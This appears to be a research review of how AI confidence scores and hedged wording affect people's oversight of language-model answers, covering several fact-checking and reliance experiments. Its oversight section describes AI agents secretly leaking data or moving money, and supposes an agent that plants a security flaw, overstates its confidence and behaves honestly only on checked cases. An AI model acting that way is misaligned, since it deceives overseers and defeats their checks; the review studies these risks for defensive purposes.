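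In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' default wording. The table shows how well the models' confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

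The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information the models had about their likely errors. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, which the choice of questions may partly explain. The researchers picked questions from every level of model confidence, so the two models were right only about half the time, and readers could not have known that the set was unusually hard for the models.

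The other 179 people read explanations with different wording and lengths. They gave the highest estimates when the explanation was worded as "sure", lower ones for "somewhat sure", and the lowest for "not sure". They also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words.

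Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. These estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and no participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence.

The better estimates also didn't lead to more correct answers on the exam questions. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment with numeric scores, knowing when to doubt the AI was of little use to people who had no better answer of their own.

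An AI's confidence may also affect people's confidence in themselves. Koch (2026) suggests in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that readers can mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding. Koch cites the *As Confidence Aligns* experiment, in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the AI's stated confidence and stayed higher after the AI was gone. That experiment used numeric scores, so it doesn't show that fluent wording has the same effect.

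### How people respond to hedges

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that began with different phrases. Participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I would answer it's", and 96% that began "I am certain it's".

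Many of the phrases between these extremes have no clear order. People relied on "I'm fairly sure" 68% of the time and "I'm pretty sure" 52% of the time, though few speakers would intend a difference. The percentages rise in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The 16-point gap may therefore reflect only four judgements.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of hedging. In the study, 404 online workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. These were lightly edited from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chosen so that four were right and four were wrong.

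One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The rest of each answer, including its links to sources, was the same.

| Group | People | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
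|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 104 | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 75% | 73% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in their effects on agreement or accuracy, so the study gives only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

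People's willingness to use the system again differed more clearly, averaging 2.9 on a 1-to-5 scale with first-person hedges, 3.4 with impersonal ones and 3.3 with none. A company could therefore lose users by choosing the wording that best protected them from errors. Microsoft nevertheless cites this study in its design guidance and gives first-person hedges as an example to follow, while warning that measures against over-reliance can backfire.

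### Selective doubt or less trust overall?

Hedging helps oversight if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. Kim and colleagues examined this by separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The last column below shows the catch rate.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
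| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

These estimates come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions, so small differences mean little. But in both groups, a hedge raised the catch rate by more than it lowered accuracy on the AI's right answers. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges couldn't have shown people which answers were wrong. This difference probably arose because people checked hedged answers more often. In the first-person group, people said they had based their answer on their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

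The AI's high error rate also helped. Before rounding, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. It would therefore raise average accuracy only on answers with more than about a 26% chance of being wrong (3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 0.26). An impersonal hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when it was wrong, so its threshold is about 43%. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong one time in ten, random hedges would help them catch more of its errors but make them less accurate overall.

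The two kinds of hedge may also work differently. People who saw first-person hedges caught 44% of the errors that had no hedge, compared with 33% among people who saw impersonal hedges or no hedges at all. First-person hedges may work partly by lowering trust in everything the AI writes, since "I'm not sure" may suggest a weakness in the AI, while "it's not clear" suggests a problem with one question. Participants' explanations fit this idea, in that 21% of the first-person group put the doubt down to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group.

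Neither group caught fewer of the unhedged errors than people who saw no hedges. But in the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, high scores did lower the share of errors people caught. A missing hedge may be less reassuring than a high score, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Poelitz and colleagues cite Kim's study as evidence that hedging reduces acceptance without improving accuracy, but first-person hedges did improve accuracy in that study. In Poelitz and colleagues' own puzzle study, hedges based on the AI's uncertainty led people to reject many more right picks without clearly helping them catch wrong ones. People in Kim's study could look up a doubtful answer, whereas those in the puzzle study had only a recorded conversation to judge from. Hedges that are only loosely related to the AI's errors may still help an overseer who can check the answer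 independently.

Wording can also help people catch mistakes without expressing doubt. When the AI's message described the piece it had picked, people accepted 57% of the wrong picks, down from 78%, and still accepted 79% of the right ones. The AI sounded equally confident, but people could compare the description with their instruction and notice a mismatch. The long explanations in the exam experiment didn't help in this way, probably because most readers knew too little about the subjects to spot a mistake.

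### How well recent models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Hedges can help an overseer decide which answers to check only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers. Older results are a poor guide to whether it is, because models have changed so much. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which four chatbots and human participants all overestimated how well they would do on tasks such as trivia, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Measurements from 2026 show large differences between models.

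*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average stated confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the study's standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Its stated confidence also covered a wider range.

GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence is hard to correct because nearly all its scores were between 90% and 100%, whether its answers were right or wrong. In the buried-evidence condition, 22 of the 26 errors (85%) it made with at least 60% confidence were in that range, far above the 40% break-even share in the earlier invented example. An overseer who checked only the answers below 90% would have missed those 22 errors.

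Other models did better at the top of the scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. The average calibration error was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for Gemini 3, although Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model. At the highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was under one percentage point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 points for Gemini 3.1. An overseer could therefore safely check the most confident answers less closely for some of these models but not others.

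A newer model isn't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and 50% confidence on every answer scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation. Within each generation, larger models scored better than smaller ones. Part of that advantage may come from accuracy, since a model that is confident and usually right gets a low Brier score even if it is just as confident when it's wrong.

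Confidence can be informative even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of settling each, which had to be at least 50%. An audit excluded 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714 for separating the problems it resolved from those it didn't. The model made these estimates before starting work, so they would help someone choose which problems to assign, but they don't show how well it could judge a finished proof.

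### How training can reward confident wording

A model that gives a sensible percentage when asked may still sound too sure in ordinary conversation. Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 separately how likely each puzzle piece was to be the right one. Its average confidence in its picks was 55%, close to its 53% accuracy across all recorded turns, but its ordinary messages rarely showed this doubt. When the researchers replayed the conversations, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. All three used general hedges less than 1% of the time.

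Training on human approval may be part of the reason models sound confident even when they are wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the first model learns to write replies that the second scores highly. If people prefer confident replies regardless of accuracy, sounding confident raises the model's score even when it is wrong. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues argue that RLHF penalizes expressions of uncertainty in this way.

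Several of the experiments suggest that people would give this kind of feedback. In the logic-puzzle study, participants rated confident suggestions as more useful. Kim's participants were less willing to use a system that said "I'm not sure", and Steyvers's readers put more trust in longer explanations. This evidence is indirect because none of these people were training a model. Raters who check the facts before choosing a reply could instead reward replies that express doubt where it is warranted.

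A model may still have information about its own errors after RLHF. Tian and others, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, found that the stated confidence of RLHF-trained models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. A developer could therefore ask the model for a separate confidence estimate and use it to choose the wording of the answer, much as Steyvers and colleagues did in a simulation.

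Hedged wording would still be only as accurate as the confidence estimate behind it. When Poelitz and colleagues added look-alike pieces to the puzzle, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. When the models received the boards as images, their top choice changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike. Their confidence in the new choice was nearly as high as in the old one, so hedges based on these estimates would have made such errors sound almost as certain as right answers.

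## Does showing confidence help people check the work of language models?

There is no good evidence so far that a confidence score helps people check the work of language models. In the study that tested this most directly, people who saw an AI fact-checker's full output did about as well with its confidence score as without it. The score was more useful for deciding which answers people should check. A second study, on a wider range of tasks, found almost no benefit from using confidence this way. In that study's deception-detection tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

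### How the fact-checking experiments worked

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority rating as the right answer.

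The researchers also built an AI fact-checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples written by skilled raters. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran the program 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs that failed an automatic format check, leaving about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. Because the program chose only between "accurate" and "inaccurate", its confidence could not fall below 50%. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

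The overseers were paid online workers, recruited for general competence rather than skill in fact-checking. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers describes the setup as a kind of sandwich, in which the workers are worse at fact-checking than the AI, which is worse than the experts. Researchers can therefore study how people supervise a system that outperforms them while experts still know the right answers.

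### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The AI alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Raters working without AI were right 75.1% of the time individually, and the majority vote of each sentence's raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote did better than the AI, with 71.3% right compared to 60.5%.

Using the raters' majority verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because the 280 sentences are only 14.6% of the total, so an improvement of 10.8 points on them adds 1.6 points overall. When raters also saw the AI's search results and evidence for the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. In both cases the score only determined which verdict was used, and the raters never saw it.

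This method leaves most of the AI's errors unchecked. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were in the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI's confidence was above 62%, which the rule never sends to a person. Even in the best version, about three quarters of the remaining errors are in those sentences.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to make the result look better. However, a range of cut-offs below 74% also did better than the AI alone, so the benefit doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

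The extra two points from showing evidence are less certain. The raters who saw evidence took part in a later experiment that was open to everyone from the earlier ones, so they had more practice than the unaided raters they were compared with. In a third wave of experiments, practised raters reached 90.3% under the same rule without help and 90.5% with evidence. Practice could therefore explain at least half of the two-point gain.

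An organization with one overseer per case would also gain less, because these figures depend on several people voting. With evidence, individual raters were correct on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, while their majority vote was correct on 84.5%. If only one person had checked each doubtful sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8%.

### Ten ways to show the AI's work

To find out what raters should see, the researchers ran ten experiments with separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

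- search results alone
- search results and the quotations selected as evidence
- one of six combinations of reasoning (always with evidence), verdict and confidence
- a "debate", in which one full output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not

The confidence display combined a label and a number, such as "low (65%)". Raters could also read an explanation that the percentage was roughly the chance that the AI's verdict was right.

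On the 280 doubtful sentences, raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. (The caption of one graph gives 69.3%, but the lower figure fits the detailed results.) Search results and evidence raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate. None of the six displays with reasoning, a verdict or confidence differed significantly from no help.

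Those averages hide large effects in both directions. In the table, the figures marked "about" are approximate conversions from the study's regression results.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% or more | about 53% |
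| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 43% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them much more accurate on the sentences the AI judged correctly and much less accurate on the ones it misjudged. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI misjudged 39.5% of these sentences. By the break-even formula, showing the evidence, reasoning and verdict would raise average accuracy if the AI were wrong in fewer than about 44% of cases.

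Raters over-relied on the AI despite several on-screen warnings that its output could be misleading. A bonus didn't prevent this either. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict got only about 40% of these sentences right, even with the bonus. Higher pay did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments described earlier. Checking a maze mostly takes effort, whereas a fact-checker who tries harder may still find the AI's mistaken reasoning convincing.

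Evidence may have worked better because raters could read a quotation and draw their own conclusion, even where the AI had drawn the wrong one. But this result could be due to chance, since it had a p-value of 0.023 and was the best of nine comparisons. Even if none of the nine displays had any effect, there would be a roughly one in five chance of at least one comparison looking that strong. The claim that evidence does no harm when the AI is wrong is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with a loss of several points.

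### Did the confidence score make a difference?

In the experiments, showing raters the AI's verdict with a confidence score made them significantly less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong (p = 0.042), while showing the verdict alone did not. At first sight, this suggests that the score causes over-reliance.

However, the researchers compared each display with no help, not with the other display. Two displays can have almost the same effect even if one result is barely statistically significant and the other narrowly misses significance.

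Judging by the published figures, this could have happened here. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with a score lowered the log odds of a correct answer by 0.356 in the regression. The estimated drop for the verdict alone is between 0.172 and 0.343. This means raters were right about roughly 53% of these sentences with the score, and between 53% and 57% with the verdict alone. The two estimates differ by at most 0.18, and the standard error of the difference should be about the same size, so even the largest possible difference would be far from significant.

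When the display included evidence, reasoning and a verdict, by contrast, raters followed the AI slightly less if they also saw a confidence score, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the change in log odds was −0.636 with the score and −0.768 without it. When the AI was right, raters were correct 84% of the time with the score and 86% without it. A score that expresses doubt might well have this effect, but these differences are also too small to distinguish from chance.

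Raters tended to take longer when the display included confidence, so there is no sign that the score encouraged them to rush.

A larger experiment of the same kind would still reveal little about confident errors. The results cover only sentences where the AI's confidence was between 50% and 62%. If the program labelled 65% as "low", it presumably labelled all of these "low" too. Raters in these groups never saw a sentence with confidence above 75%, so they had no confident answers that they could check less carefully. The experiment mainly shows that people can over-rely on a verdict even when the screen shows that the AI has low confidence in it, as the French pathologists did with the slides of larynx tissue.

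### Practised raters did worse with the full output

In the third wave, the researchers drew on the same pool of raters, many of whom now had practice. Without help, these raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% of the doubtful ones, up from 67.3% in the second.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence as well as the evidence were right about only 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, significantly fewer than raters without help (p = 0.004). Raters who saw the same output without the confidence score did not do significantly worse than raters without help.

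Showing the score again seems to be the cause, but the direct comparison is weak evidence for that. When the researchers analysed majority votes on sentences with confidence of up to 70%, they estimated an effect of −0.404 with the score and −0.239 without it, each with a standard error of about 0.18. The score looks somewhat harmful in this wave and somewhat helpful in the previous one, but neither difference is reliable.

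A simpler explanation for why the full output now did harm is that the raters had improved, while the AI was still right about only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. A rater who is right 74% of the time alone has more correct answers to lose by following the AI, and fewer wrong ones to fix. *Human-AI Complementarity* therefore describes the best form of help as a "moving target" that depends on the raters' current skill. A display that helped new staff in an organization's tests could become harmful a few months later as they improve.

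The raters in this wave judged all 1,918 sentences, including those where the AI was confident, so the experiment could have measured how a high confidence score affects the catch rate. However, the paper reports the harm only for the doubtful sentences. Across the whole set, raters with AI help did better than those without it and worse than the AI alone, but their improvement over unaided raters could have come just from agreeing with the AI more often.

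### Combining people and AI on a wider range of tasks

Xu and colleagues, whose comparison of people with GPT-5-mini was discussed earlier, tried to extend the benefits of combining the two beyond fact-checking. They used 1,886 questions from nine sources. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, stating its confidence each time, and at least three people answered each question.

The researchers set aside 300 questions that the AI almost always got right. They used 40% of the others to calibrate the scores and choose cut-offs, then tested the resulting rules on the remaining 952. This avoided a problem in the DeepMind study, where the team chose a cut-off using the same questions they tested it on.

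The majority vote of the people who answered each question was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI. The best rule for choosing between the majority's answer and the AI's was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, a difference of about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, barely higher than its chance of finding an effect where none exists.

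A much larger gain was unlikely because the rules used the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of the questions. People were also less accurate than GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, people did better than the AI on doubtful sentences, so handing those to them improved the result.

The researchers also tested whether AI help would make people more useful on these low-confidence questions. One group saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation but no confidence score.

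| | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with the top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 46 questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| 76 questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The 17.4-point gain when the AI was right was statistically significant, but the 5.3-point gain when it was wrong was not. People still adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues describe as over-reliance. But there is no sign that the suggestions lowered their overall accuracy on these questions, since people without help had already got about four in five of them wrong. The difference between the two gains is only borderline significant, so the study gives modest evidence that the suggestions helped more when the AI was right.

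The participants were laypeople, although many of the questions required expert knowledge. They could also search the web and use other AI tools, so some of the "unaided" answers may have involved AI. All the results come from one small model, whose training data may have included some of the public test questions.

### Can confidence reveal a failure to spot deception?

Three of the nine sources tested whether people and GPT-5-mini could recognize deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. They contained 306 transcripts, and the task was to say whether the assistant's behaviour in each was suspicious. In some, a tutor tried to persuade a user to click a suspicious link or run hidden code. In others, an assistant argued for a false answer, or an AI agent completed an office task while secretly doing something harmful, such as leaking information. The rest showed ordinary behaviour.

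GPT-5-mini was right about 76.8% of the transcripts, but its confidence gave almost no indication of which ones it had misjudged. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating the confidence, and none had an AUROC above 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so recalibration can't solve this problem. On 191 low-confidence questions from across the whole collection, the best method reached 0.81.

The scores may have been somewhat informative, however. The AUROC was calculated for all three kinds of transcript combined, which could hide informative confidence within each kind if confidence was higher overall for the transcripts the AI found hardest. The paper also gives two accounts of the transcripts of AI agents that are hard to reconcile. In one, GPT-5-mini was highly confident but right only 59.4% of the time, while in the other, its confidence was too low and rose with its accuracy.

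*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found more informative confidence scores. Its 3,957 AI safety questions covered topics including deception, unsafe actions and bias. Across several of the datasets, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These figures may partly reflect differences between easy and hard datasets, but they suggest that the result for GPT-5-mini doesn't apply to every model.

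Even so, the scores did little to help find the AI's mistakes. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But the rules based on confidence did slightly worse on average than using whichever of the two was more accurate.

The missed opportunities were concentrated in the tasks most relevant to oversight. On deception and unsafe actions, three methods of choosing whether a person or the AI should answer all missed the same 59% or so of the human answers that would have corrected an AI error. One measured confidence by the AI's agreement with itself, and the other two had a language model read the question and decide who should answer.

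In some of these cases, the AI was confidently wrong. In one task, people and AI decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. On 39 unsafe instructions, all five of Sonnet's answers wrongly approved the action, so its confidence, measured by agreement, was 100%. The people who rated these instructions had correctly refused them, but the rule resolved ties in the AI's favor and discarded their answers.

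Xu and colleagues also tested a display that showed confidence, and it failed on deception for a different reason. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered them, and marked each answer with a green badge if it was confident or an orange one if it needed help. People filled in the orange answers and could change the green ones. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one.

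The final answer was wrong on all 17 deception transcripts in the test set. In one transcript, a tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and GPT-5-mini confidently answered 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Neither list included a question about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The badges may have been accurate for the gardening questions, but an overseer who followed them would have had no reason to look for deception.

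### Supervising systems that outperform their overseers

When an AI is more accurate than its overseer, the overseer is useful in the cases that the AI gets wrong and the overseer gets right. AI help can reduce the number of those cases even while it makes the overseer more accurate overall.

Shi and colleagues measured how often raters were right on questions the AI got wrong. One group saw three possible answers from Sonnet, without confidence scores. They were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Another group worked through smaller questions with Gemini and saw its confidence in each answer. They were right on 21.8% of the questions Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% for raters without help.

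Overall accuracy changed much less. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions, and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. The study didn't randomly assign raters to groups, so differences between the raters could explain some of the lost corrections. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the similar results don't show that displaying confidence made no difference.

All of this concerns systems that make honest mistakes. A system that might mislead its overseer raises a further problem, because its stated confidence is part of the output the overseer is supposed to check. Suppose an AI agent with a hidden goal writes a program containing a deliberate security flaw. If the agent has to say how likely the program is to be safe, reporting 99% serves its goal better than reporting 60%. The high score would then reassure the overseer about a program that especially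 needs checking.

Measuring agreement between repeated answers doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Agreement indicates how stable an answer is, and a model can repeat a deliberate falsehood consistently. The 50 runs in the DeepMind study all came from the same program, so if that program had a consistent reason to approve a false sentence, all 50 runs could approve it.

Good calibration in tests also offers limited protection against an AI that deliberately misreports its confidence. Calibration is measured on cases where someone knows the right answer. A system that could recognize such cases might report its confidence honestly on them and exaggerate it elsewhere. This argument is theoretical, and neither the DeepMind study nor Xu and colleagues' study tested an AI that did this.

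In the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini judged the behaviour of other assistants. Its confidence was uninformative even though there is no evidence that it was trying to deceive anyone. This suggests that a separate AI monitor can be fooled without any sign of doubt. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may also share blind spots with the systems they monitor. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues for keeping people involved partly because an AI rater could itself sabotage the checking.

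A low confidence score is somewhat more credible than a high one, because a system trying to get an answer accepted has little to gain by casting doubt on it. An overseer could reasonably check low-scoring answers more closely without relaxing checks on the rest. But low scores could also mislead if a system gave them to harmless answers to use up the overseer's time.

Confidence estimates taken from a model's internal activity might be harder to manipulate than the confidence it reports. Xu and colleagues suggest developing such estimates to detect when a model is confidently wrong. Shi and colleagues tried several on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. None consistently improved on the performance of people or the AI alone, whichever was better, although some worked on particular tasks.

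People may catch errors that an AI misses, even if the AI is better overall. In Xu and colleagues' study, people noticed when a tutor was steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting suspicious links and code. The kind of threat could therefore be a better guide than the AI's confidence to who should check a transcript. But this pattern comes from a small number of disagreements. When Shi and colleagues had a language model assign questions using rules based on the earlier findings, the results were on average no better than using the AI alone.

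The hardest problem is how to check the confidence scores once no expert is more reliable than the AI. The DeepMind researchers knew that their AI's confidence was well calibrated, and that 62% was a useful cut-off, because trained fact-checkers had supplied the right answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* acknowledges that such answers will become harder to obtain as AI improves. Without them, an overseer could still see a score of 95%, but would have no direct way to find out how often answers with that score were right.

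## How should people who supervise AI assistants use confidence?

People who supervise AI assistants should add checks when the AI's confidence is low, but where a mistake would be serious, they should rarely drop checks because confidence is high. Sending doubtful cases to a person has better experimental support than showing that person a confidence score. Hiding the AI's output until the overseer has looked at the case may also help, and so may a warning, but neither has worked every time.

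### Sending cases to people or showing them the score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) reports the fullest comparison of routing and display, a fact-checking experiment. The researchers paid American adults to judge online whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its token probabilities, and the screen showed the resulting probability that the statement was true, so figures near 0% and near 100% both indicated high confidence.

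In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but how they compared with the AI varied widely with the probability shown. When it was 50%, people were right about 62% of the time, while copying the AI would have been no better than chance. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI.

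People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. Yet they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When they rated a statement as certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An overseer can therefore check less because of a high score and still overrule the AI too often.

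In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI's predictions | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.7% |
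| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its predictions | 74.9% |

The best policy lets the AI decide whenever its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the rest after seeing its prediction. Showing them the prediction added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. The DeepMind fact-checking study also found that routing doubtful cases to people raised accuracy.

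Displaying the probability in every case raised accuracy by about 3.5 points over no AI help. But the probability that a statement is true conveys the AI's answer as well as its confidence, so this gain doesn't show that the confidence was useful. The exact probability doesn't seem to matter much, since people did just as well when it could take only three values (24%, 57% and 81%).

Under the best policy, no person ever sees the AI's confident errors, which is a serious drawback for oversight. This drawback grows as AI improves, because a larger share of the remaining errors falls among confident answers. The policy also treats all errors as equally harmful.

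GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right about 86.4% of the statements. Agarwal and colleagues project that the best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%. Sol has between a 50% and a 69% chance of being right on the statements sent to people, so those statements would contain between a third and a half of its errors. The other half to two thirds would get no human check. For GPT-4o, the same calculation puts the share of errors left unchecked below half.

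These projections assume that people would react to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol's real error rate is also lower than it looks. The researchers traced 12 of the 20 apparent errors they examined to wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a smaller experiment. Twenty people solved visual puzzles while seeing the AI's probability for each possible answer, and they were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers calculated that if the AI's answer had been final whenever its top choice was much more probable than its second, accuracy would have risen to 69.5%, but the share of the AI's errors that people corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

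Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed error is. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers with 95% confidence, and five are wrong. A reviewer catches two of the five but also rejects 10% of the 95 right answers, or 9.5 on average. The review does more harm than good if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, it is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than 4.75 times as harmful as rejecting a right answer.

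An organization should route cases by what could go wrong as well as by the AI's confidence, and send the most consequential ones to a person whatever the confidence score. With a large payment, for example, a needless rejection may waste a few minutes, while a missed error may lose the whole sum. The AI might as well decide trivial cases.

### Asking for a judgement first

Designers can also change when the overseer sees the AI's output. A team led by Trafton Drew of the University of Utah tested software that made people search an image before they saw the marks from computer-aided detection (CAD), according to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*.

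Drew and colleagues made 384 artificial images in which the target was a perfect letter T among Ls and imperfect Ts. In the first experiment, 30 students searched for targets with and without ordinary computer-aided detection (CAD) marks. The students were much less likely to find a target if CAD had missed it, especially when 10% of the images contained a target rather than 50%. The researchers suggest that people who expect CAD to mark most targets demand stronger evidence before reporting an unmarked one.

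In the second experiment, 31 other students saw CAD's finding for a spot only after they had clicked on it. CAD's misses no longer affected their performance. The system gave a small but significant benefit when targets were rare and none when they were common.

This is encouraging for oversight, where errors are usually rare. But CAD was originally meant to alert people to spots they had overlooked, and it can't do that if a finding appears only after a click. Also, the participants were students looking for letters, so radiologists might respond differently.

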